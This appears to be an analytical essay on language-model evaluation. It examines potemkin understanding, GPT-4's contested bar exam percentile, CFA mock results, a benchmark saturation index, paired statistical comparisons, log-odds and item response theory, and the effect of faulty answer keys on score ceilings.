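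Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels each possible example as valid or invalid. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions that, of all the interpretations a person might hold, only the correct one answers without error. A model might hold an interpretation that no person would, and answer the keystone questions correctly but get other examples wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that fail to rhyme, and then recognises that they do not rhyme.

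They accept that a score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions predicts about 95% on other questions from the same source. They doubt that it predicts performance on different tasks that use the same concepts. A keystone fails only if a model can answer its questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept in some new way. The measurements matter because the existence of new misunderstandings doesn't show that this happens.

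In the main experiment, seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and did so correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing new examples and 40% of the time at editing existing ones. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would correspond to guessing.

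The researchers also asked each model to produce examples and later judge them. On the same doubled scale, inconsistency averaged 0.22, or about 11% of cases. It was 0.64 for GPT-4o but only 0.03 for o3-mini, a reasoning model. In a further test, models wrote and answered new questions related to MMLU items they had got right, then marked the answers. The resulting rate was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a lower bound. On the doubled scale, this means the model's mark differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. Although o3-mini had been more consistent than GPT-4o in the first test, it did worse in this one, with 0.66 against 0.46.

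A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, defining a concept is a poor test of understanding even for people. The post also complains that the researchers did not measure how often people fail the tasks. They only gave examples of failures that they thought no person who understood the concept would produce. The post also argues that doubling inflates the figures. That is fair for the classification task, but the post wrongly halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled. Even with its lower figures, the post accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

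The objection about definitions is the strongest of these. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered it by requiring correct classifications as well as a definition before counting the keystone as passed, but models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on later tasks. Professional exams, however, test much more than definitions. GPT-4o misjudged about 27% of examples in the potemkin study, and it scored nearly 17 points lower on CFA Level II than on Level I, which demands less application. An exam that requires enough application can therefore expose some of the weakness that definition questions miss.

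All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study still challenges the common habit of treating a model's correct explanation like a student's, because the model's explanation is weaker evidence that it can use the idea.

### GPT-4's place among bar exam candidates

Comparisons with people can also mislead. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. The researchers who tested it placed the score near the 90th percentile of candidates, and that percentile became a popular measure of the model's ability.

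Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that GPT-4's percentile was based on February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and as a group they score well below the usual standard. Tech Brew (2024) reported that GPT-4 placed at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays when compared with July candidates. Martínez estimated that it placed at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays when compared with first-time test takers. The original researchers rejected the conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

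GPT-4's score was 297 in all of these calculations, and only the comparison group changed. That was enough to turn a claim that it outperformed nine in ten candidates into a claim that its essays were below average. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that anyone who wants to compare the model with actual lawyers should use only the candidates who passed. But no comparison group would show how much law GPT-4 knew, and for the mastery claim, the share of the syllabus a model can handle matters more than the number of people it beats.

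### Knowing a subject without making human mistakes

Much of the sceptical case rests on differences between models and people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for one form of this, dismissing a model's way of solving a problem as not really competent because people solve it differently. The paper also criticises overlooking side factors that stop a model from showing what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a failure to a child failing a test because she does not understand the question's wording. A model that cannot produce its answer in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability.

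There is also a risk of measuring machines against an inflated idea of human competence, an error for which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows the term "anthropofabulation". When a qualified accountant misapplies a rule, colleagues usually call it a slip, but people may treat the same mistake by a model as proof that it never understood the rule. The potemkin study is open to this criticism because it has no human error rate for comparison.

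The Spanish results show why a model shouldn't have to find the same questions hard as humans do to count as having knowledge. On 147 questions, the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. The candidates averaged 24.4% on these questions and the models 79.5%. (A different set of 147 questions, which all the models got right and most candidates missed, shares 77 questions with this one.) A model that followed the human pattern more closely would have had to get more of these questions wrong, which would make it a worse source of medical knowledge.

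Riemer and Peter reply to arguments of this kind by pointing out that nobody thinks a calculator understands mathematics just because it solves equations quickly. The comparison counts against the claim that language models understand, but less strongly against the claim that they have mastered codified knowledge. People trust a calculator's arithmetic without thinking it understands anything, because engineers know how it works and it gives the right answer whatever numbers are entered. A language model's design provides no comparable guarantee, so trust in its answers has to come from tests.

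Those tests have to be broader than the ones that are enough for people. Suppose a model makes a mistake the question writers did not foresee in a CFA calculation. Its result may match none of the three options, and it can then recalculate until it gets a result that does. The exam record would show a correct answer and no sign of the mistake.

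## The view that saturation is a fact about the test

Supporters and critics of the mastery claim both treat near-perfect scores as evidence about the models, but a third view holds that they are better evidence about the exam. The best models score so close together near the top of the scale that the exam no longer separates them, which is called saturation. Saturation alone neither proves nor disproves mastery. Ten mathematicians would saturate a test of the multiplication tables because they know them, and ten cheats with the answers would get the same scores.

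### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the top models. Under their definition, the top models' scores must be so close that the differences could be due to chance, and must be approaching the highest score that models can reach in practice. That ceiling may be below 100%, for example because some answers in the key are wrong.

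If the scores are close together but not near the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too small or too noisy to show how they differ. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. In their conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The conditions for saturation don't include reaching human level, because good human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and models that pass human level can still differ from one another. Human experts score 87.0% on the medical questions of MedQA, for example, which leaves 13 points above them where a stronger model can outscore a weaker one.

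Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral. If a benchmark is a valid measure of a well-defined ability, a tie near the ceiling may mean that the models have acquired that ability. If the test is too short or too narrow, the same tie may hide weaknesses that a better test would expose. Determining which is the case requires looking beyond the scores to how the test was made and how the models do on other tests.

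### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how saturated a benchmark is by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. They use the fifth-best because most of the benchmarks they studied had results for about five to seven strong recent models.

Each score has a standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from sampling the questions. For a score s, written as a share between 0 and 1, they calculate it as

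SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / m), with m = n^α.

Here n is the number of questions, m is an "effective" number of questions, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 1, m equals n and the formula is the ordinary one for independent questions. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes m the square root of n.

If s₁ is the best model's score and s₅ the fifth-best model's, the normalised range is

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).

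R is the gap between the two models divided by the standard error of that gap. By the usual 95% convention, researchers count a gap as real if R is above 1.96. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²),

where exp(x) means e to the power x and e is about 2.718. S is 1 if the two models have the same score, 0.37 if R is 1 and 0.02 if R is 2. Akhtar and colleagues label values below 0.01 "very low", those from 0.01 to 0.3 "low", from 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", from 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 or more "very high".

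### The index applied to the CFA mocks

Patel and colleagues' mock exams show how much depends on α. With step-by-step prompting, the five best models on the 540 Level I questions were Gemini 3.0 Pro with 16 errors, GPT-5 with 18, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 21, Grok 4 with 22 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 28. The best score was 97.0% and the fifth-best 94.8%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points.

With the full test size (α = 1), the standard error of that gap is 1.2 points. R is about 1.85, just under 1.96, so this method cannot reliably distinguish Gemini 3.0 Pro from Claude Opus 4.1. Yet S is about 0.03, which counts as "low" saturation. This label is misleading because an R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of 0.02, so any benchmark with an index between 0.02 and 0.3 is labeled "low" even though its first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable.

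With the default setting (α = 0.5), the formula treats the 540 questions as if there were only 23. The models' answers are the same, but the standard error rises to 5.8 points, R falls to about 0.38 and S rises to about 0.86, which counts as "high".

The same thing happens to the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as examples. The table compares each benchmark's published index with the value the formula gives at full test size.

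| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S, default | R, full size | S, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| CFA Level I mocks | 540 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.88 | Below 0.001 |
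| CFA Level II mocks | 176 | 6.3 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.15 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.70 | Below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench is the most awkward case because it counts as highly saturated by default, yet at the test's full size the scores of its first- and fifth-ranked models are nearly three standard errors apart.

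Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of benchmark size for a practical reason: their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full size the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. Statistically, the choice is hard to defend for an exam like Level I, where it makes the standard error 4.8 times as large. Some increase is justified when questions come in groups, because a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, grouping made the standard error 1.4 to 2.1 times as large, and he cites increases of up to three times on real benchmarks. A modest correction therefore makes sense for Level II, where the four questions in each set share a case, but the Level I questions are separate.

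Akhtar and colleagues tested how their choice of settings affected the labels. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. Changing it to 0 left 23.3% with the same label, and using the third-best model instead of the fifth-best left 48.3%. They report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label, although three of the five examples in the table move by two or more. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore better suited to comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than to deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

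The index also doesn't match the definition, which requires scores near the ceiling. The index uses the best model's score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and S measures only how close together the models are. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, though its top scores are about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation.

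### Comparing models on the same questions

All these calculations treat the two scores as if the models had taken different exams, which wastes information. Wang (2025) illustrates this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second student may only have had an easier exam. If both had taken the same exam, the same ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better.

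A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models on each question. If A and B are the two models' marks on a question, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. The more alike their successes and failures are, the less chance variation remains in the difference. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers report these paired differences, with their standard errors, whenever they compare models.

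For questions marked right or wrong, the calculation is simple, because only the questions on which the models disagree matter. If b is the number that only the better model got right and c the number that only the weaker one got right, the gap in standard errors is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

For Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on Level I, b − c is 12 however many errors they share, because one model made 28 errors and the other made 16. If they shared none, z would be 12/√44, or 1.81. If they shared four, z would be 12/√36, or 2.0, which is enough to distinguish them. Patel and colleagues published the errors by topic but not by question, so the actual number of shared errors is unknown. The topic counts allow at most 12, which would give a z of 2.68.

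Two models making these numbers of errors independently would share about one, so four shared errors are more than chance would be likely to produce. But some questions are hard for every model, and a wrong answer key would mark down every model that knew the right answer. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score. If that holds on Level I, the gap is at least 2.3 standard errors. Publishing each model's answers question by question might therefore be enough to show a difference between two models that appear tied, without adding questions to the test.

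The benefit can be large on small tests. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison can detect a gap of 11 points and a paired comparison can detect 8. If each model also answers every problem many times and researchers average the results, they can detect gaps of 2 to 4 points. Averaging helps because a model may answer the same question differently each time, but it doesn't reduce the luck of which questions the exam contains, which still matters for a claim about a whole syllabus.

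However, pairing the answers does not always change the result. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 comparisons between models showed a significant difference, whether or not he paired the answers.

The number of comparisons made the difference, because with many pairs, some will look different by luck. In his simulation of four equally good models, testing each of the six pairs separately at a 5% error rate produced at least one false difference 19.2% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4.2%. On the real data, only three of the five significant differences remained significant after the correction.

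The top five models on Level I form ten pairs, so this correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.81. Even the value for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 falls short, because it is at most 2.68. Someone who had decided in advance to compare only those two models might find a real difference, but the data cannot support a ranking of all five.

### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text benchmarks. They started with 190 that appeared in 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those in regular use with adequate data, and added others to cover more types of test. The sample includes MMLU, MedQA, LegalBench and HEAD-QA, a collection of questions from Spanish healthcare exams. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

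On the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This is good evidence that close scores at the top are common. The exact number is less certain, because it depends on α and the index counts stagnated benchmarks too. The leaderboards also predate the models of late 2026.

Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could easily be due to chance, but age also mattered in a statistical model that included all the properties together. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, even if nobody leaks the questions. That would explain the age pattern, but so would models becoming more capable over time.

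The finding about test size is partly built into the formula. Suppose the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 94%. With the default setting, S is 0.91 if the test has 500 questions and 0.39 if it has 50,000, even though the scores are the same. Larger tests do measure small gaps more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound, but the correlation is not independent evidence for that advice.

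Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test sets, whose questions the makers keep hidden, resist saturation better than public ones. They also say their data reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. The sample cannot support that, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, against 29 of the 56 public ones, a one-sided exact test would put the probability of such a result by chance at about 6%. That misses the usual 5% threshold, so counting saturated benchmarks could not have shown that privacy helps, however well it worked. Comparing the index values uses a little more information, but four private benchmarks are still too few.

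The comparison of formats uses better data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 of similar age with open-ended answers. With groups of this size, the comparison could easily miss a difference in saturation rates of less than about 25 percentage points. The result is evidence against the idea that requiring written answers is enough to keep a benchmark useful, but a moderate benefit is still possible. The result also concerns how long a benchmark can distinguish between models, and a written exam could saturate as fast as a multiple-choice one and still be better evidence of knowledge.

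Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, so the effect of language is hard to separate from that of age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, which is mildly encouraging for professional exams, since practitioners write them.

### Hardt's argument about rankings

Even if the top models are tied, a score might still help rank models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that they are best at ranking. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He explains his reasoning in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

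According to statistical theory, researchers should keep a test set locked away, yet for decades they have published their test sets and competed on them. Hardt argues that this worked because the models' rankings carried over to other data even though their scores did not. His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image collections, including one that researchers made as different from it as possible. He concludes that rankings rather than scores are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

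Koyejo cites the clearest evidence for this in *Compass and certificate*. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Koyejo, who also co-authored the saturation study, compares a benchmark to a compass, which shows the direction of progress, rather than a certificate, which has to guarantee a level. Mastery is a claim about a level of performance, so even a perfectly reliable ranking could leave open whether the best model knows the whole syllabus or only more of it than its rivals.

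Some recent language model tests show the same pattern. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges marked 1,602 pieces of work by nine models on scientific tasks. They ranked the pieces in nearly the same order but disagreed about how high the scores should be. Two judges gave two models an average score of at least 8, and the third gave no model an average that high. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how urgent a medical case is. Leaving out one source of cases changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points. The best and worst models kept their places, but some in between moved by as many as five places.

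Hardt himself doubts that the stable model rankings of the ImageNet years extend to language models. Developers train these models on large parts of the internet, and outsiders do not know how much test-like material each model was trained on. A weaker model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test", as he puts it. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the strongest ones.

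His remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without this training, the benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to test similar skills. After it, the rankings were very consistent. This supports the idea that models have a stable order, but that order reflects how well they perform after preparation. The mastery claim is about what a model knows as released, and extra training on exam questions could supply some of the missing knowledge.

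### Rankings when the top is tied

The smaller the gaps between models, the less stable their ranking. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that when half of the 899 questions in its knowledge test were repeatedly drawn at random, the best model kept first place 94% of the time and the order of the top ten changed little. But it warns that the test cannot distinguish models less than about two points apart. CFA Level I has fewer questions, and the four best models are within 1.1 points of one another. Gemini 3.0 Pro made two fewer errors than GPT-5. Even if both models missed as many of the same questions as the topic counts allow, that lead would be only about 0.6 standard errors, so the odds of either one beating the other on a new exam would be close to even.

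The results of Patel and colleagues support this. Three different models took first place across Level I, Level II and the two parts of Level III. These exams test partly different skills, so some of the changes in first place may reflect real strengths. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o took the bottom three places in all four, always in the same order. Hardt's argument therefore still holds between generations of models, where the gaps are wide, but it is little help in choosing among the current leaders.

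Scores on these exams have also been more repeatable than the ImageNet example would suggest. When answering directly, GPT-4 and ChatGPT each scored almost exactly the same on the 2024 Level I mock exams as on a different company's 2023 exams. With step-by-step prompting, however, GPT-4 did better on the 2024 exams. A model can therefore score about the same on two sets of exams with one prompt but differently with another.

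## How a ceiling distorts measured progress

A ceiling makes the best models hard to rank and can make progress look slower than it is. Once a model scores 64% on an exam, later models can improve on it by at most 36 points, but once a model scores 97%, they can improve by only three. A chart of scores by year will therefore flatten near the top even if models keep improving at the same pace.

### Percentage points and log-odds

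The CFA Level I results show how a ceiling can make progress appear to slow. With step-by-step prompting on 540 questions, Patel and colleagues found that ChatGPT made 192 errors, GPT-4 made 103, GPT-4o made 51 and GPT-5 made 18. Each gain was smaller in percentage points than the one before, but each model eliminated a larger share of the previous model's errors, with reductions of 46%, 50% and 65%.

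Statisticians often handle this problem by converting percentages into log-odds. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a model can always gain more.

| Model | Errors | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
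|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 192 | 64.4% | | 0.595 | |
| GPT-4 | 103 | 80.9% | 16.5 | 1.445 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 90.6% | 9.6 | 2.261 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 96.7% | 6.1 | 3.367 | 1.11 |

On this scale the slowdown disappears. The last gain is the largest, but this is weak evidence of a speed-up, because GPT-5 made so few errors that a few more or fewer would change its log-odds considerably. The 95% margin of error on its gain over GPT-4o is about ±0.55. The steps also cover unequal periods of time. The version of ChatGPT in the study dates from January 2024, seven months after the version of GPT-4.

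The slowdown doesn't reappear after correcting for lucky guesses. If each model picked at random among the three options when it couldn't answer a question, the four models could answer about 47%, 71%, 86% and 95% of the questions without guessing. The successive gains in log-odds are then 1.05, 0.89 and 1.14.

The right scale depends on the purpose. A firm that pays staff to correct every wrong answer should count errors, and for that firm the step from ChatGPT to GPT-4 was worth far more than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Log-odds are better for measuring how much the models' ability rose, provided equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal steps in ability.

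The choice of scale can also decide whether a finding holds. In *From Small to Large*, the larger of each provider's two models led the smaller by 10.1 points on multiple-choice medical questions, and by 13.4 points without the answer options. The gap widens in points but not on the odds scale, because the multiple-choice scores were already close to the ceiling. The answer options therefore seem to help the small models catch up only when the gap is measured in points.

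### Item response theory

The usual justification for log-odds comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give the two-parameter version, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Rearranging the formula gives log-odds of a(θ − b), so the log-odds of success on any one item rise linearly with ability. An exam mixes easy and hard items, so the log-odds of a total score are only roughly linear in ability.

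The Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, assumes that every question separates stronger from weaker test-takers equally well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, found that on one test the Rasch estimates of ability had a correlation of 0.99 with average scores and ranked the language models identically. So when every language model has answered the same questions, the theory changes the distances between them more than their order.

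It also shows how much a question can reveal about a test-taker. In the two-parameter model, the information from an item is

I = a²P(1 − P).

A test that provides more information estimates ability with less error. For an item that a model answers correctly half the time, P(1 − P) is 0.25. For one it answers correctly 97% of the time, it is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, less than an eighth as much. If all 540 Level I items discriminate equally well, they provide at most as much information about a model that averages 97% as would 63 items that it answers correctly half the time. The true figure is probably lower, because items that the model is certain to get right provide no information.

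Adaptive tests avoid this waste by choosing each question to suit the test-taker's estimated ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace the full set on several of the benchmarks. But the method does not work on a saturated exam, because it needs questions that the best models get wrong about half the time.

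### Faulty questions and the true ceiling

A perfect test-taker scores 100% only if the answer key is also perfect. If the key gives the wrong answer to a question, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. If two options are defensible, a model may lose the mark for choosing the one not in the key.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common faulty questions are in MMLU, the best-known collection of exam questions. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects, and the paper estimated from this sample that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. These include unclear questions, questions with no right option or several, and answer keys that name the wrong option. The error rate was 57% in virology and above 10% in professional law.

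In virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the sampled questions but 91% on those without errors. A reader of the original score would have concluded that the model was ignorant of much of the subject. With the faulty questions excluded, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. Across MMLU, a model that was marked wrong on every faulty question could score at most about 93.5%. The leading models of mid-2024 scored about 88%, so they had less than half as much room to improve as the distance to 100% suggests. The actual ceiling is somewhat higher, because a model can still match the answer key on an unclear question.

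Other benchmarks have similar faults. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a language model for Arabic, wrong answer keys limit the attainable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit of MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as probably wrong. Marking software can also be at fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

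As scores approach the ceiling, faulty questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors. The medical study used an AI auditor to check 107 questions that all twelve of its main models missed and 60 that all twelve solved. The auditor flagged 65 of the missed questions as faulty or disputable, and none of the solved ones. It classed 18 of the 65 answer keys as plainly wrong and one as outdated, and the remaining questions as ambiguous or open to another answer. An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models, so doctors would need to confirm the count. Even so, questions that every strong model misses are a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key.

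Land and Bikel turned this idea into a statistical test. They added an upper limit to the formula for P, which caps the chance that any model, however able, matches the key. For each question, they tested whether the models' answers better fit a curve that rises to 100% as ability increases or one that falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong. They applied the test to nearly 21,000 questions and 114 models. GPT-5.4, rather than human experts, reviewed the 200 questions ranked most suspect and judged that 95% had wrong keys. The test works only when models disagree, so researchers have to separately check the questions that every model answers the same way.

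Faulty questions can also push scores up, so a benchmark's error rate doesn't translate directly into a ceiling. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found wrong labels on about 10.5% of the items in a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. A program that scores 98.8% on it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. OpenAI audited the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The best models still passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests rejected good solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

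### The Modigliani–Miller question

Patel and colleagues print in full the question on Modigliani and Miller's Proposition I, which may be one of the disputable ones. GPT-5 chose option B, that any increase in the cost of equity must exactly offset the greater use of cheaper debt, but the keyed answer is option C, that shareholders demand a higher return as debt grows.

Suppose shareholders require a 10% return from a company without debt, and lenders charge 5%. If the company then finances itself half with debt and half with shares, Proposition I implies that its average cost of capital stays at 10%. Shareholders must therefore require 15%, because 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. Option B describes this exact balance, while option C describes only which way the shareholders' return moves.

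Both statements follow from the same theory, but B is closer to Proposition I and C to Proposition II. The official explanation even ends with the point that the overall cost of capital does not change, which is essentially GPT-5's answer. Patel and colleagues judged that the model "picked the wrong focus".

The answer key is defensible too. Option B refers to "any increase" in the cost of equity, but shareholders may also demand a higher return because the business itself has become riskier, and cheaper debt would not offset that increase. B is therefore false if read strictly. But few candidates would read it so strictly in a question about borrowing, so the item is best classed as having two defensible answers.

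This was apparently GPT-5's only error among the 41 questions on corporate finance, so accepting its answer would give it full marks in the topic. The model's other errors would still stand. In a Level II ethics case, for example, GPT-5's answer was that two analysts had sold a financial model without their employer's consent. Under the answer key, the analysts did nothing wrong because they had offered it to the firm first and disclosed the sale.

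### If ten of the 540 keys were wrong

One disputed question isn't enough to estimate how many of the 540 CFA answer keys are wrong, but even a small number would matter. If ten were wrong, a candidate who knew everything would score 98.1%, only half a point above Gemini 3.0 Pro's best result.

Suppose also that GPT-5 answered all ten questions with bad keys correctly but was marked wrong. Only eight of its 18 errors would be real, and its error rate would fall from 3.3% to 1.5% on the 530 valid questions. If the three older models also lost all ten marks, the log-odds gains between successive models would be 0.90, 0.93 and 1.70. The percentage-point gains would hardly change, at 16.8, 9.8 and 6.2. The ten bad keys barely affect the older models' results, because those models made many other errors, but they hide a third of GPT-5's log-odds gain over GPT-4o.

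Wrong answer keys probably don't explain all of the top models' errors. If a key is wrong and all six reasoning models know the right answer, the question counts as an error for all six. The error counts by topic show that this can have happened on at most nine questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 16 errors under the same prompt, so another reasoning model gave the keyed answer on at least seven of those questions. Only an expert review of the questions could establish how many of the errors are real.

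### Putting many tests on one scale

One way round the ceiling of a single test is to combine many tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. They adapted item response theory by treating each benchmark as a single large item:

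score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the steepness of the curve. Two models need not have taken the same tests. If one took an easy test and a medium one, and the other took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links them.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about five times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but on CFA Level I it is only two thirds as large in percentage points. The model versions differ slightly between the two studies, and the index covers much more than finance, but the contrast shows that an exam can measure little further progress once scores are nearly perfect. Ho and colleagues also found that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is weak evidence of an acceleration, since their method detected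 one in 38% of simulations that had none.

The index depends on strong assumptions. Ho and colleagues use one number for a model's capability, although Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test with images. They also assume that scores can rise to 100%, so where faulty questions lower the ceiling, the calculation treats the unreachable points as a lack of capability. And because they use each benchmark's average score, splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the result.

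According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model qualifies for the current version of the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. The units have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index can combine so many benchmarks because its scale isn't tied to any outside measure, but that this also makes the result harder to interpret.

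Changing the tests in a quality index can alter the measured gaps between models even when it barely changes their ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar measure of quality to track the price of AI services. Leaving out benchmarks that the models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.998 with the original), but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73. Anyone who uses such an index to measure the speed of progress should therefore check how much the result depends on the choice of tests.

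### Information lost in pass/fail scoring

A score can also reach its limit while models could still do the tasks better. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing and running programs. Most of these tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an agent that barely meets the standard gets the same mark as one that far exceeds it.

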